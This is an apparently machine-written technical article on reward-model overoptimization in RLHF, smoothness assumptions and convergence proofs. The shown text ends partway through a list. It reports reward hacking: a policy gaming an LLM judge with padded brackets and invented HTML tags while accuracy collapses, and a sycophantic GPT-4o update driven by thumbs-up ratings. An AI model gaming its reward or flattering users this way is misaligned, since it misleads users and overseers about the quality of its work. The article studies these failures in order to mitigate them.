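# Smoothness assumptions about reward models over text, and the overoptimization guarantees that survive without them

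## How reward models score text and what overoptimization is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of chat assistants use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to rate every output during training. They adjust a language model until its responses score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the estimate is imperfect, with enough optimization the score can keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Researchers try to prove limits on the damage, generally by assuming some kind of regularity, for example that similar texts get similar scores or that very large errors are very rare. Such assumptions are hard to justify for text, because it is made of discrete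 symbols and most possible texts are unlike anything in any training set.

### Language models as distributions over strings

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09. For a fixed prompt $x$, a language model is therefore a probability distribution over responses $y$. The reinforcement-learning literature calls this distribution a policy and writes it $\pi(y \mid x)$. Optimization starts from the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a model that can already follow instructions.

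With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and people will only ever judge a tiny fraction of them. Text is also discrete, so no string lies halfway between "yes" and "no".

### Training on comparisons

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking supplied all of its pairs (36 of them for nine responses). The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training then minimizes, on average over the pairs,

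$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the response that the labeler chose, $y_r$ the one that the labeler rejected, and $r_\theta$ the reward model with parameters $\theta$. A lead of two points for the chosen response means a predicted preference of 88% and a loss of 0.13. If the rejected response leads by two points, the loss is 2.13.

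The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The labels are also noisy: InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so even a model that fitted the labels perfectly would be fitting judgments on which people differ.

Developers build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which turns an internal vector into next-token probabilities, with a linear layer that turns the same vector into one number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this design. No function after the linear layer restricts its output to a fixed range, so Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, calls the reward "unbounded by construction" and rejects the common assumption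 that rewards lie in a known interval as unrealistic. A largest score does exist for a trained model with fixed weights and a maximum input length, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. But that score can't be determined from the architecture or from the loss, which keeps shrinking as the gap between two responses' scores widens and never reaches zero.

### Two ways to optimize a score

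Most RLHF maximizes the score minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second expression is the KL divergence, measured in nats. A policy that drops the worse half of the reference policy's outputs, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest has a divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use the KL penalty, according to Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

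This objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}$. The penalty is therefore soft. With $\lambda = 1$, if the reference policy produces one response a billion times less often than another, the rarer response is still the more likely of the two under the solution if its score is 21 points higher. We can't rule this out without knowing how high scores can go.

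Best-of-n is a simpler method that draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes it as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". The standard formula for its divergence from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ and 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. Mroueh showed that for text this formula is in general an upper limit on the divergence, not necessarily its exact value. The limit grows slowly, since a thousandfold increase in samples adds at most about seven nats to it.

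### Proxy reward, true reward and the error between them

The score that gets optimized is the proxy reward, $\hat r(x,y)$. The quality that the designer actually wants is the true reward, $r(x,y)$, which the proxy only estimates. The reward error is the difference, $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)$. Averaging over a policy's responses and comparing with the reference policy gives an identity that needs no assumptions at all beyond the averages being finite:

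$$\text{gain in true reward} \;=\; \text{gain in proxy reward} \;-\; \text{rise in average error}.$$

Suppose that early optimization raises the proxy reward by 2 points and the average error by 0.5, so true reward rises by 1.5. If further optimization adds 1 point of proxy reward and 1.8 of error, true reward falls by 0.8, but the training curve doesn't show the drop because it tracks proxy reward. This second stage is overoptimization, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

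How a proxy's error varies across responses therefore matters more than its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Even if the constant is a thousand points, the proxy ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n under it does no systematic harm. A proxy causes systematic harm only when its error is larger on the responses that optimization favours.

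Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, Lambert explains, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets high scores even on new prompts, but the scores measure the wrong thing. Ordinary checks can miss this problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert traces the failure to a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and users in trials had preferred the new version.

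### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Most later work builds on measurements from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking the fall in true reward requires repeated measurement, and human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, mostly with no KL penalty. They tracked both the proxy score and the gold score throughout.

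The gold score rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and with the reference policy's gold score set to zero, two short formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, or roughly 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. It would return to zero at 25 nats, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to get there. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta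 - 1}$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold score formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they chose it from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it, which makes KL a poor scale for comparing the two methods. When the researchers added a KL penalty, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty did not improve the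 gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

The experiment's curves average over prompts, and results on a single prompt are erratic. For a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, the response with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

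Gao and colleagues work out what would happen if the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for noise, in proportion to the variances. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of true reward. The true reward would keep rising, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score fell. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens. The experiment does not isolate this cause, but [attacks on reward models] suggest the same explanation.

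The experiment's design unavoidably limits what it can measure. The gold model is a network of the same family as the proxies, so they may share mistakes, and the experiment does not measure any gap between the labels and what people really want.

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall, but it also shows that an imperfect proxy does not always produce this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used written grading criteria as the proxy reward, the gold score on medical prompts peaked at 31.2% near training step 240, then declined as the proxy climbed to 72%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the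 best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and settled how the amount of data affects the results, which Gao and colleagues had left open. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some runs. Growth is slow either way. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

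### What smoothness would buy

Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they could query the gold model as often as they liked. In practice, people judge only a small fraction of the possible responses (for InstructGPT, at least four for each of about 33,000 prompts), and any guarantee has to extend from those to the rest. The classic way to do this is to assume smoothness. A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|f(a) - f(b)| \le L \cdot \text{dist}(a,b)$ for every pair of inputs. For example, $f(x) = 3x$ has constant 3. Moving $x$ from 2 to 2.5 changes the output by 1.5, which is 3 times 0.5.

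Applying a Lipschitz condition to text requires a distance between texts, such as the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Suppose the error in the reward had a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, meaning that it changed by at most 0.1 per edit. If people checked a response and found no error in its reward, then every response within five edits of it, checked or not, would have an error of at most 0.5. Whether real reward models have a useful Lipschitz constant, under this distance or a better one, is an empirical question.

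Researchers also assume smoothness to prove that a training algorithm converges. But a policy can converge to bad responses that score highly, so a convergence proof does not answer the harder question of what one must assume about a function on strings before a high proxy score is evidence of true quality.

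## Smoothness in the parameters, which convergence proofs assume

An optimizer does not edit responses. It changes the policy's parameters, and the probabilities of the responses change with them. A proof that training converges therefore needs the objective to vary smoothly with the parameters, and it can leave open how the reward varies from one text to the next. The usual condition is that the objective $J(\theta)$ is gradient-Lipschitz, which optimization papers call "smooth":

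$$\|\nabla J(\theta) - \nabla J(\theta')\| \le \beta\,\|\theta - \theta'\| \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

Under this condition, the gradient at a point accurately predicts how the objective changes a short distance away. A gradient step with step size $1/\beta$ raises the objective by at least $\|\nabla J\|^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 2$ and a gradient of length 0.4, the gain is at least 0.04.

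### A jagged reward still gives a smooth objective

Take one prompt, a finite set of possible responses and the simplest kind of policy, a tabular one, in which every response $y$ has its own adjustable parameter $\theta_y$. The softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities, and the objective is the average reward:

$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}}, \qquad J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - J(\theta)\big).$$

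So raising a response's parameter helps if its reward is above the current average, and the effect is larger for likelier responses. Differentiating again, along a direction $v$ of length 1, gives the curvature

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2} J(\theta + t v)\Big|_{t=0} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - J(\theta)\big)\,(v_y - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, v_y.$$

Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. No reward differs from the average by more than $R$, so the curvature is at most $R$ times the variance of $v_y$ under the policy. That variance is at most 1/2, because the entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$, and numbers within a range of width $w$ have a variance of at most $w^2/4$. The objective is therefore gradient-Lipschitz with $\beta = R/2$. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy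 Gradient Methods*, proved the same property with a constant of 5/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. The argument above tightens that constant to 1/2.

This argument never compares two responses as texts, so the objective is just as smooth even if deleting a comma moves the reward from 1 to 0. The version without the comma is another response with its own parameter. The objective's smoothness depends only on the range of the reward, not on the number of responses.

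*Beyond Stationarity* (2023) derives a constant of $2(H-h)R^*$ for multi-step decisions, where $H-h$ is the number of steps left and $R^*$ is the largest reward per step, so this constant also grows in proportion to the reward. A reward model's largest score is unknown in practice, so $\beta$ is unknown too. A step size chosen for a range of 1 is 20 times too long if the range is really 20. Developers can fix this by clipping the scores. For example, clipping them to between −5 and 5 gives $\beta = 5$ for any text. A KL penalty makes the constant larger again, because one of its effects is to add $\lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to each response's reward. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one in a million, the response's log probability is about −1,382, which can widen the range by 138 points when $\lambda = 0.1$.

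Real language models use a network to compute the logits, the numbers that go into the softmax, instead of having a separate parameter for every response. The smoothness of the objective therefore also depends on the network. For logits that are weighted sums of fixed features, *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) bounds the curvature by $3\lambda_{\max}(\phi\phi^\top)$ times the length of the gradient with respect to the logits, where $\phi$ is the matrix of features and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Making every feature ten times larger multiplies this eigenvalue by 100.

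No finite smoothness constant holds for all possible weights of a deep network. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the difference between their logits is $ab$, the product of two weights in successive layers. The average reward is $\sigma(ab)$, and its curvature in $a$ reaches about $0.1\,b^2$. That is nearly 1,000 at $b = 100$, and $b$ has no upper limit. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply weights across many layers. If a transformer's activation functions have no kinks, a finite constant does exist on any bounded region of its weights. The condition therefore holds along any actual training run, but developers do not know the constant.

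### From a smooth objective to the highest score

Smoothness guarantees progress only while the gradient is clearly above zero. By itself it leads to a point where the gradient vanishes, and such a point can be far from the best one. Proofs of convergence to the best point usually add gradient domination, which means that the gradient can be small only if little improvement remains. For the tabular softmax policy, Mei and colleagues proved

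$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\| \ge \pi_\theta(y^*)\,\big(r(y^*) - J(\theta)\big),$$

where $y^*$ is the response with the highest reward. The bound is weak when the policy rarely produces $y^*$, and they showed that this weakness is unavoidable. With rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5, the average reward is almost a full point below the maximum, but the gradient has a length of only 0.0024.

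Mei and colleagues combined the two properties to prove that gradient ascent converges to the highest reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, exact gradients, a step size of 2/5 and a start at equal probabilities for all $K$ responses, the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most $5K^2/t$. With three responses, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after 4,500 steps. With the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the same guarantee requires $5 \times 10^{942}$ steps. A good reference policy is a better start than equal probabilities, but the guaranteed number of steps still grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability that the best response has during training. For text, the theorem therefore guarantees eventual convergence but gives almost no information about how long it takes.

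### Converging to the worst response

The reward in these theorems is the function the algorithm maximizes, which in RLHF is the proxy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 2. Shifting and rescaling the proxy scores to lie between 0 and 1 gives 1/3 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and these scores satisfy every condition of the theorem.

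Starting from equal probabilities, 4,500 steps of gradient ascent bring the average rescaled score to within 0.01 of its maximum. A and B both score at least 2/3 below C, so their combined probability is then at most 1.5%. The average true reward has fallen from 0.5 to at most 0.015, because gradient ascent has provably converged to C, the worst response.

A KL penalty changes where the optimum lies but does not correct the proxy. Let the reference policy produce A 20% of the time, B 79.9% and C 0.1%. The exact solution of the penalized objective then gives these averages:

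| Strength of the KL penalty, $\lambda$ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

True reward rises as the policy moves from B to A, then collapses once C takes over, the pattern Gao and colleagues measured. The objective is smooth at every value of $\lambda$ in the table. Mei and colleagues also proved that an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy, speeds up convergence so that the shortfall shrinks exponentially. In this example, a faster algorithm would just find C sooner.

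### The conditions of four RLHF proofs

Proofs about RLHF itself must also handle a learned reward model or learned preferences. The four below assume quite different conditions, but none involves a distance between responses.

The strongest assumption is linearity. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) assumes the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r(x,y) = \omega^\top \phi(x,y)$, with $\|\phi\| \le 1$, $\|\omega\| \le F$ and rewards between 0 and 1. Prompts and responses come from finite sets. The policy must be log-linear, a softmax over complete responses whose logits are also weighted sums of fixed features. Then $t$ steps of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, with $n$ comparisons and step size $e^{-2F}$, shrink the squared error in the weights in proportion to $(1 - 1/n)^t$ along the directions the data cover.

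The exponential in the step size arises because the loss can become nearly flat, not because it is steep. Its curvature in the score difference $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which never exceeds 1/4 for any $F$ but can come close to zero. At $z = 2F$, the largest difference that the bounds on $\omega$ and $\phi$ allow, the curvature is roughly $e^{-2F}$, or 1/22,000 for $F = 5$. Comparisons carry little information about the weights when the loss is that flat, so Nika and colleagues' bound on the statistical error grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$ divided by this minimum curvature, where $d$ is the number of features. With 4,096 features, $F = 5$ and the remaining factors set to 1, an error of 0.1 would require about $2 \times 10^{14}$ comparisons.

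Unlike a pure convergence theorem, this bound concerns true reward, because Nika and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to the same linear class. If the true reward differs from the best linear fit by up to $\varepsilon$, the bound grows by $2\varepsilon$, and more data does not reduce that increase. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because it is the largest error over all possible texts.

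A transformer only partly satisfies the linear conditions. A reward model's final layer is linear, so the model meets the condition if all other layers are frozen and the features and scores are rescaled. Developers usually train the other layers too, which changes the features. A transformer policy is log-linear in its final-layer weights for each next token, but it is not log-linear over complete responses with fixed features.

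Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, drop linearity. They treat RLHF as two nested problems. The outer one fits the reward model to comparisons between the current policy's outputs, and the inner one finds the best policy for that reward model. Their algorithm minimizes the outer loss plus a penalty for the policy's shortfall on the inner problem. The conditions are:

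- finite sets of states and actions, and closed, bounded and convex sets of parameters;
- a strongly convex regularizer in the inner problem, such as a KL penalty;
- an outer loss, a regularizer and value functions that are gradient-Lipschitz in the parameters;
- sufficiently accurate solutions of the inner problem throughout training;
- for tasks with several steps, that every state can be reached from every other.

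A language model with a maximum response length satisfies the finiteness condition, and the condition on reachable states does not apply if the whole response counts as one action. The smoothness conditions hold for a transformer with bounded weights and kink-free activations. However, the theorem caps the step size at the inverse of the smoothness constants, so a developer who does not know them cannot choose a step size that the theorem covers. Solving the inner problem accurately is the hardest condition to meet, since no known algorithm guarantees a near-optimal transformer policy for a given reward model. Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ over $K$ steps, up to the inner error. The end point may not be the best one, even as measured by the proxy. Shen and colleagues tested the RLHF version on Atari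 games, not on text.

To reach a global optimum with neural networks, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, assume gradient domination outright. For the outer objective $\Phi$, which measures how well reward parameters $\phi$ fit the comparisons, they require

$$\sqrt{\mu}\,\big(\Phi^* - \Phi(\phi)\big) \le \|\nabla \Phi(\phi)\|$$

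with the same $\mu > 0$ everywhere, along with smoothness of $\Phi$, an analogous pair of conditions for the inner problem and gradient noise of bounded variance. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The gradients of the reward and of $\log \pi$ have to be bounded and Lipschitz in the parameters, and the reward model class has to contain the optimum. The Fisher matrix, which is the average of $\nabla \log \pi\, (\nabla \log \pi)^\top$ under the policy, may have no eigenvalue below some $\mu_f$. The distance from any policy parameters to the optimal ones must be at most a constant times the shortfall in return. Two last assumptions limit how badly the networks approximate certain value functions. The reward for all this is a sample count. Bringing the squared shortfall in $\Phi$ down to $\varepsilon$, plus approximation errors, takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ samples, or ten million for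 $\varepsilon = 0.01$ if the hidden constants are 1.

Transformers violate the Fisher condition because each attention layer applies two weight matrices in direct succession, and doubling the first while halving the second leaves every output unchanged. Along that direction $\log \pi$ does not change, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue. This also makes Gaur and colleagues' domination constant for the policy's return zero, since it equals $\mu_f^3/2M_g^2$, where $M_g$ bounds the gradient of $\log \pi$. The same rescaling produces a second optimal policy at some distance from the first with no shortfall, which contradicts the condition on distances too, unless one measures the distance to the nearest optimum. The bounds on gradients can hold on a bounded region of weights, but nobody has shown that the fit of a transformer reward model obeys gradient domination.

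Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use no reward model and instead look for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons with a KL penalty applied to both. Their conditions again concern the parameters. The response probabilities must be $G$-Lipschitz in them, and the penalized objective must have a Lipschitz gradient. The squared gradient norm must be at least $2m$ times the shortfall, minus a tolerance, a form of gradient domination known as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. An optional correction after each step must not increase the shortfall, and the gradient estimates must have small bias and sub-Gaussian noise.

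Plain self-play also requires a strong enough KL penalty, $\lambda m \ge G^2$. Tiapkin and colleagues remove this requirement by adding a second KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its previous version. They verify the conditions for tabular softmax policies on a single prompt and for certain policies with a non-degenerate Fisher matrix, but not for transformers. A transformer can satisfy the Lipschitz and smoothness conditions on a bounded region of weights, but gradient domination remains unproved for transformers.

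Their practical algorithm nonetheless worked on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A larger Gemma model preferred its responses in 56% of comparisons with those of Online IPO, a similar method without the second penalty. The conditions are sufficient, and training can succeed without them. But language models made the comparisons, so an equilibrium under their preferences reflects their mistakes.

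### Low reward variance makes the objective flat

An objective can be smooth and still almost impossible to optimize. The gradient formula for the softmax policy implies that the gradient's norm is at most the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, gradient steps barely change the policy, even if the scores rank all responses correctly.

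Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied policies that generate text token by token through a softmax. They proved that, with exact gradients and very small steps, the time until the average of any reward, including the true one, rises by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the proxy reward under the initial policy, averaged over training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. For tabular policies, they also constructed a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly but can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises it fast because it scores one good response much higher than all others.

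To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth reward model kept the true reward's ranking but squeezed the scores together. All had the same overall scale after normalization. The variance was 0.63 for the proxy trained only on the policy's responses, 0.31 for the proxy trained only on the dataset and 0.11 for the squeezed model.

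The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate but raised the true reward much more slowly than proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. After one epoch, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy alone correlated at −0.40 with the gain in true reward, and an average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one was built to demonstrate the effect. During the first epochs, training on some proxies increased the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, because the true reward had a variance of only 0.26.

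High variance speeds up training toward whatever the proxy rewards, good or bad, but the reward error determines where training ends up. In an experiment with four publicly available reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in true reward. Razin and colleagues add that in longer runs with a proxy, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

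### Gradient regularization and reward hacking

So far smoothness has said nothing about the quality of the end point. One recent method suggests a connection. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose that reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a proxy's errors, often corresponds to sharp peaks of the proxy. They penalize the length of the gradient and maximize

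$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

which steers training towards flat regions of parameter space. The extra term needs only one more gradient, computed at slightly shifted parameters. In one setup this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

The clearest evidence comes from grade-school math problems, where correctness can be checked objectively. A small language model acted as judge, scoring answers from 1 to 5 with access to the correct answer. Without regularization, a Qwen 2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned to get high scores from the judge, but its accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. For a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy averaged over three runs was 20.7% without regularization,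 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularization. The unregularized policy filled its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and its gradient grew as the reward hacking began. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached 56.2% when a fixed rule replaced the judge, so gradient regularization did not remove the problem entirely.

With learned reward models the gains were smaller. On general instructions, a policy with 3 billion parameters beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. At 0.5 billion parameters the differences were only a few percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the training preferences and judged the final answers, so errors in its judgment would not show up in these results.

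Ackermann and colleagues also tested an indirect form of regularization that periodically replaces the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, but it did not improve that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Between replacements, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own responses fell together. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty instead did not have the same benefit.

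These results link flatness in the parameters to a more accurate proxy, but the link can't hold in general. In the three-response example, the gradient vanishes as the policy concentrates on C, the worst response, so the regularized objective still approaches its highest possible value, 2. When the method helps, it must be by changing which region training reaches, and that depends on the network and the proxy. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy may have flat but wrong maxima, in which case regularization could cause reward hacking, although they did not observe this.

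Their theoretical explanation, unlike the four convergence proofs, does assume smoothness in the response. It treats responses as points in a continuous space and the policy as a normal distribution over them. The proxy is gradient-Lipschitz in the response, and the true reward is Lipschitz with constant $L$. Suppose two responses lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than $K$, where $K > L\delta$. The true rewards cannot differ that much, so the proxy must be wrong about the pair. If a fraction $P$ of the policy's pairs are of this kind, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

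$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.013. The experiments measured gradients in the parameters. They did not measure $L$ or the change in score between neighbouring texts, so they leave open whether any reward over text is Lipschitz to a useful degree. The theory also needs a distance between responses, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to define for language models.

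## Lipschitz continuity under edit distance

The simplest candidate for a distance between responses is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define Lipschitz continuity for vectors of real numbers, the usual inputs of neural networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it more generally, for functions between any two metric spaces, which are sets with a symmetric distance that is zero only between identical items and never exceeds the total distance through a third item. Texts under edit distance form a metric space, so the Lipschitz condition applies to them unchanged.

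### Character edits and token edits

One can count edits in characters or tokens, and the counts can differ a lot. Changing "increases" to "decreases" takes two character substitutions, but one token substitution if each word is a single token. Dropping one letter from "hypertension" is one character edit, but it may be several token edits because the tokenizer may have to split the misspelled word into several pieces.

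A single token edit can usually change a response more than a single character edit can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token response has about five million neighbors that differ from it by one token substitution. If the same response has 500 characters from a set of 100, only 49,500 neighbors differ from it by one character substitution. A Lipschitz constant of 0.1 per token edit is therefore a much stronger assumption than 0.1 per character edit. If no token is longer than 15 characters, a constant of 0.1 per character edit guarantees only that a token substitution changes the reward by at most 1.5. From here on, an edit means a token edit unless stated otherwise.

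Both versions handle shifts in token position sensibly. When a word is inserted at the start of a response, edit distance counts one insertion, whereas a position-by-position comparison would count nearly the whole response as changed because every later token moves by one place.

### Every reward is Lipschitz for some constant

For texts up to a maximum length, the ratio $|f(a)-f(b)|/\text{dist}(a,b)$ takes only finitely many values, and the largest is a Lipschitz constant for $f$, however erratic $f$ is. Different texts are at least one edit apart, so this constant is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of $f$.

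The Lipschitz constant of $f$ equals the largest change in $f$ that a single edit can cause. The edits on a shortest route between two texts can be ordered with deletions first, then substitutions, then insertions, so that no intermediate text is longer than both. If no single edit changes $f$ by more than $L$, a route of $k$ edits changes it by at most $kL$.

The claim that a reward model is Lipschitz is empty unless it comes with a specific distance and constant. Suppose scores range from −5 to 5. Under edit distance, a constant of 10 rules out nothing, because a single edit may move the score from the bottom to the top. With a constant of 0.1, that change takes at least 100 edits. Multiplying all scores by ten also multiplies the constant by ten, so the meaningful quantity is the range divided by the constant, which is the smallest number of edits that could cross the range.

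*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) distinguishes a global Lipschitz constant, which holds for every pair of texts, from a local one, which bounds only the changes measured from one text. A local constant can be much smaller than the global one, but it might not hold for other texts. Certified radii are also local, since each is specific to one text.

### From labeled examples to every response

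With useful constants, smoothness would support a strong guarantee. Fix a prompt and suppose that four premises hold:

- The proxy reward $\hat r$ has Lipschitz constant $L$.
- The true reward $r$ has Lipschitz constant $L_*$.
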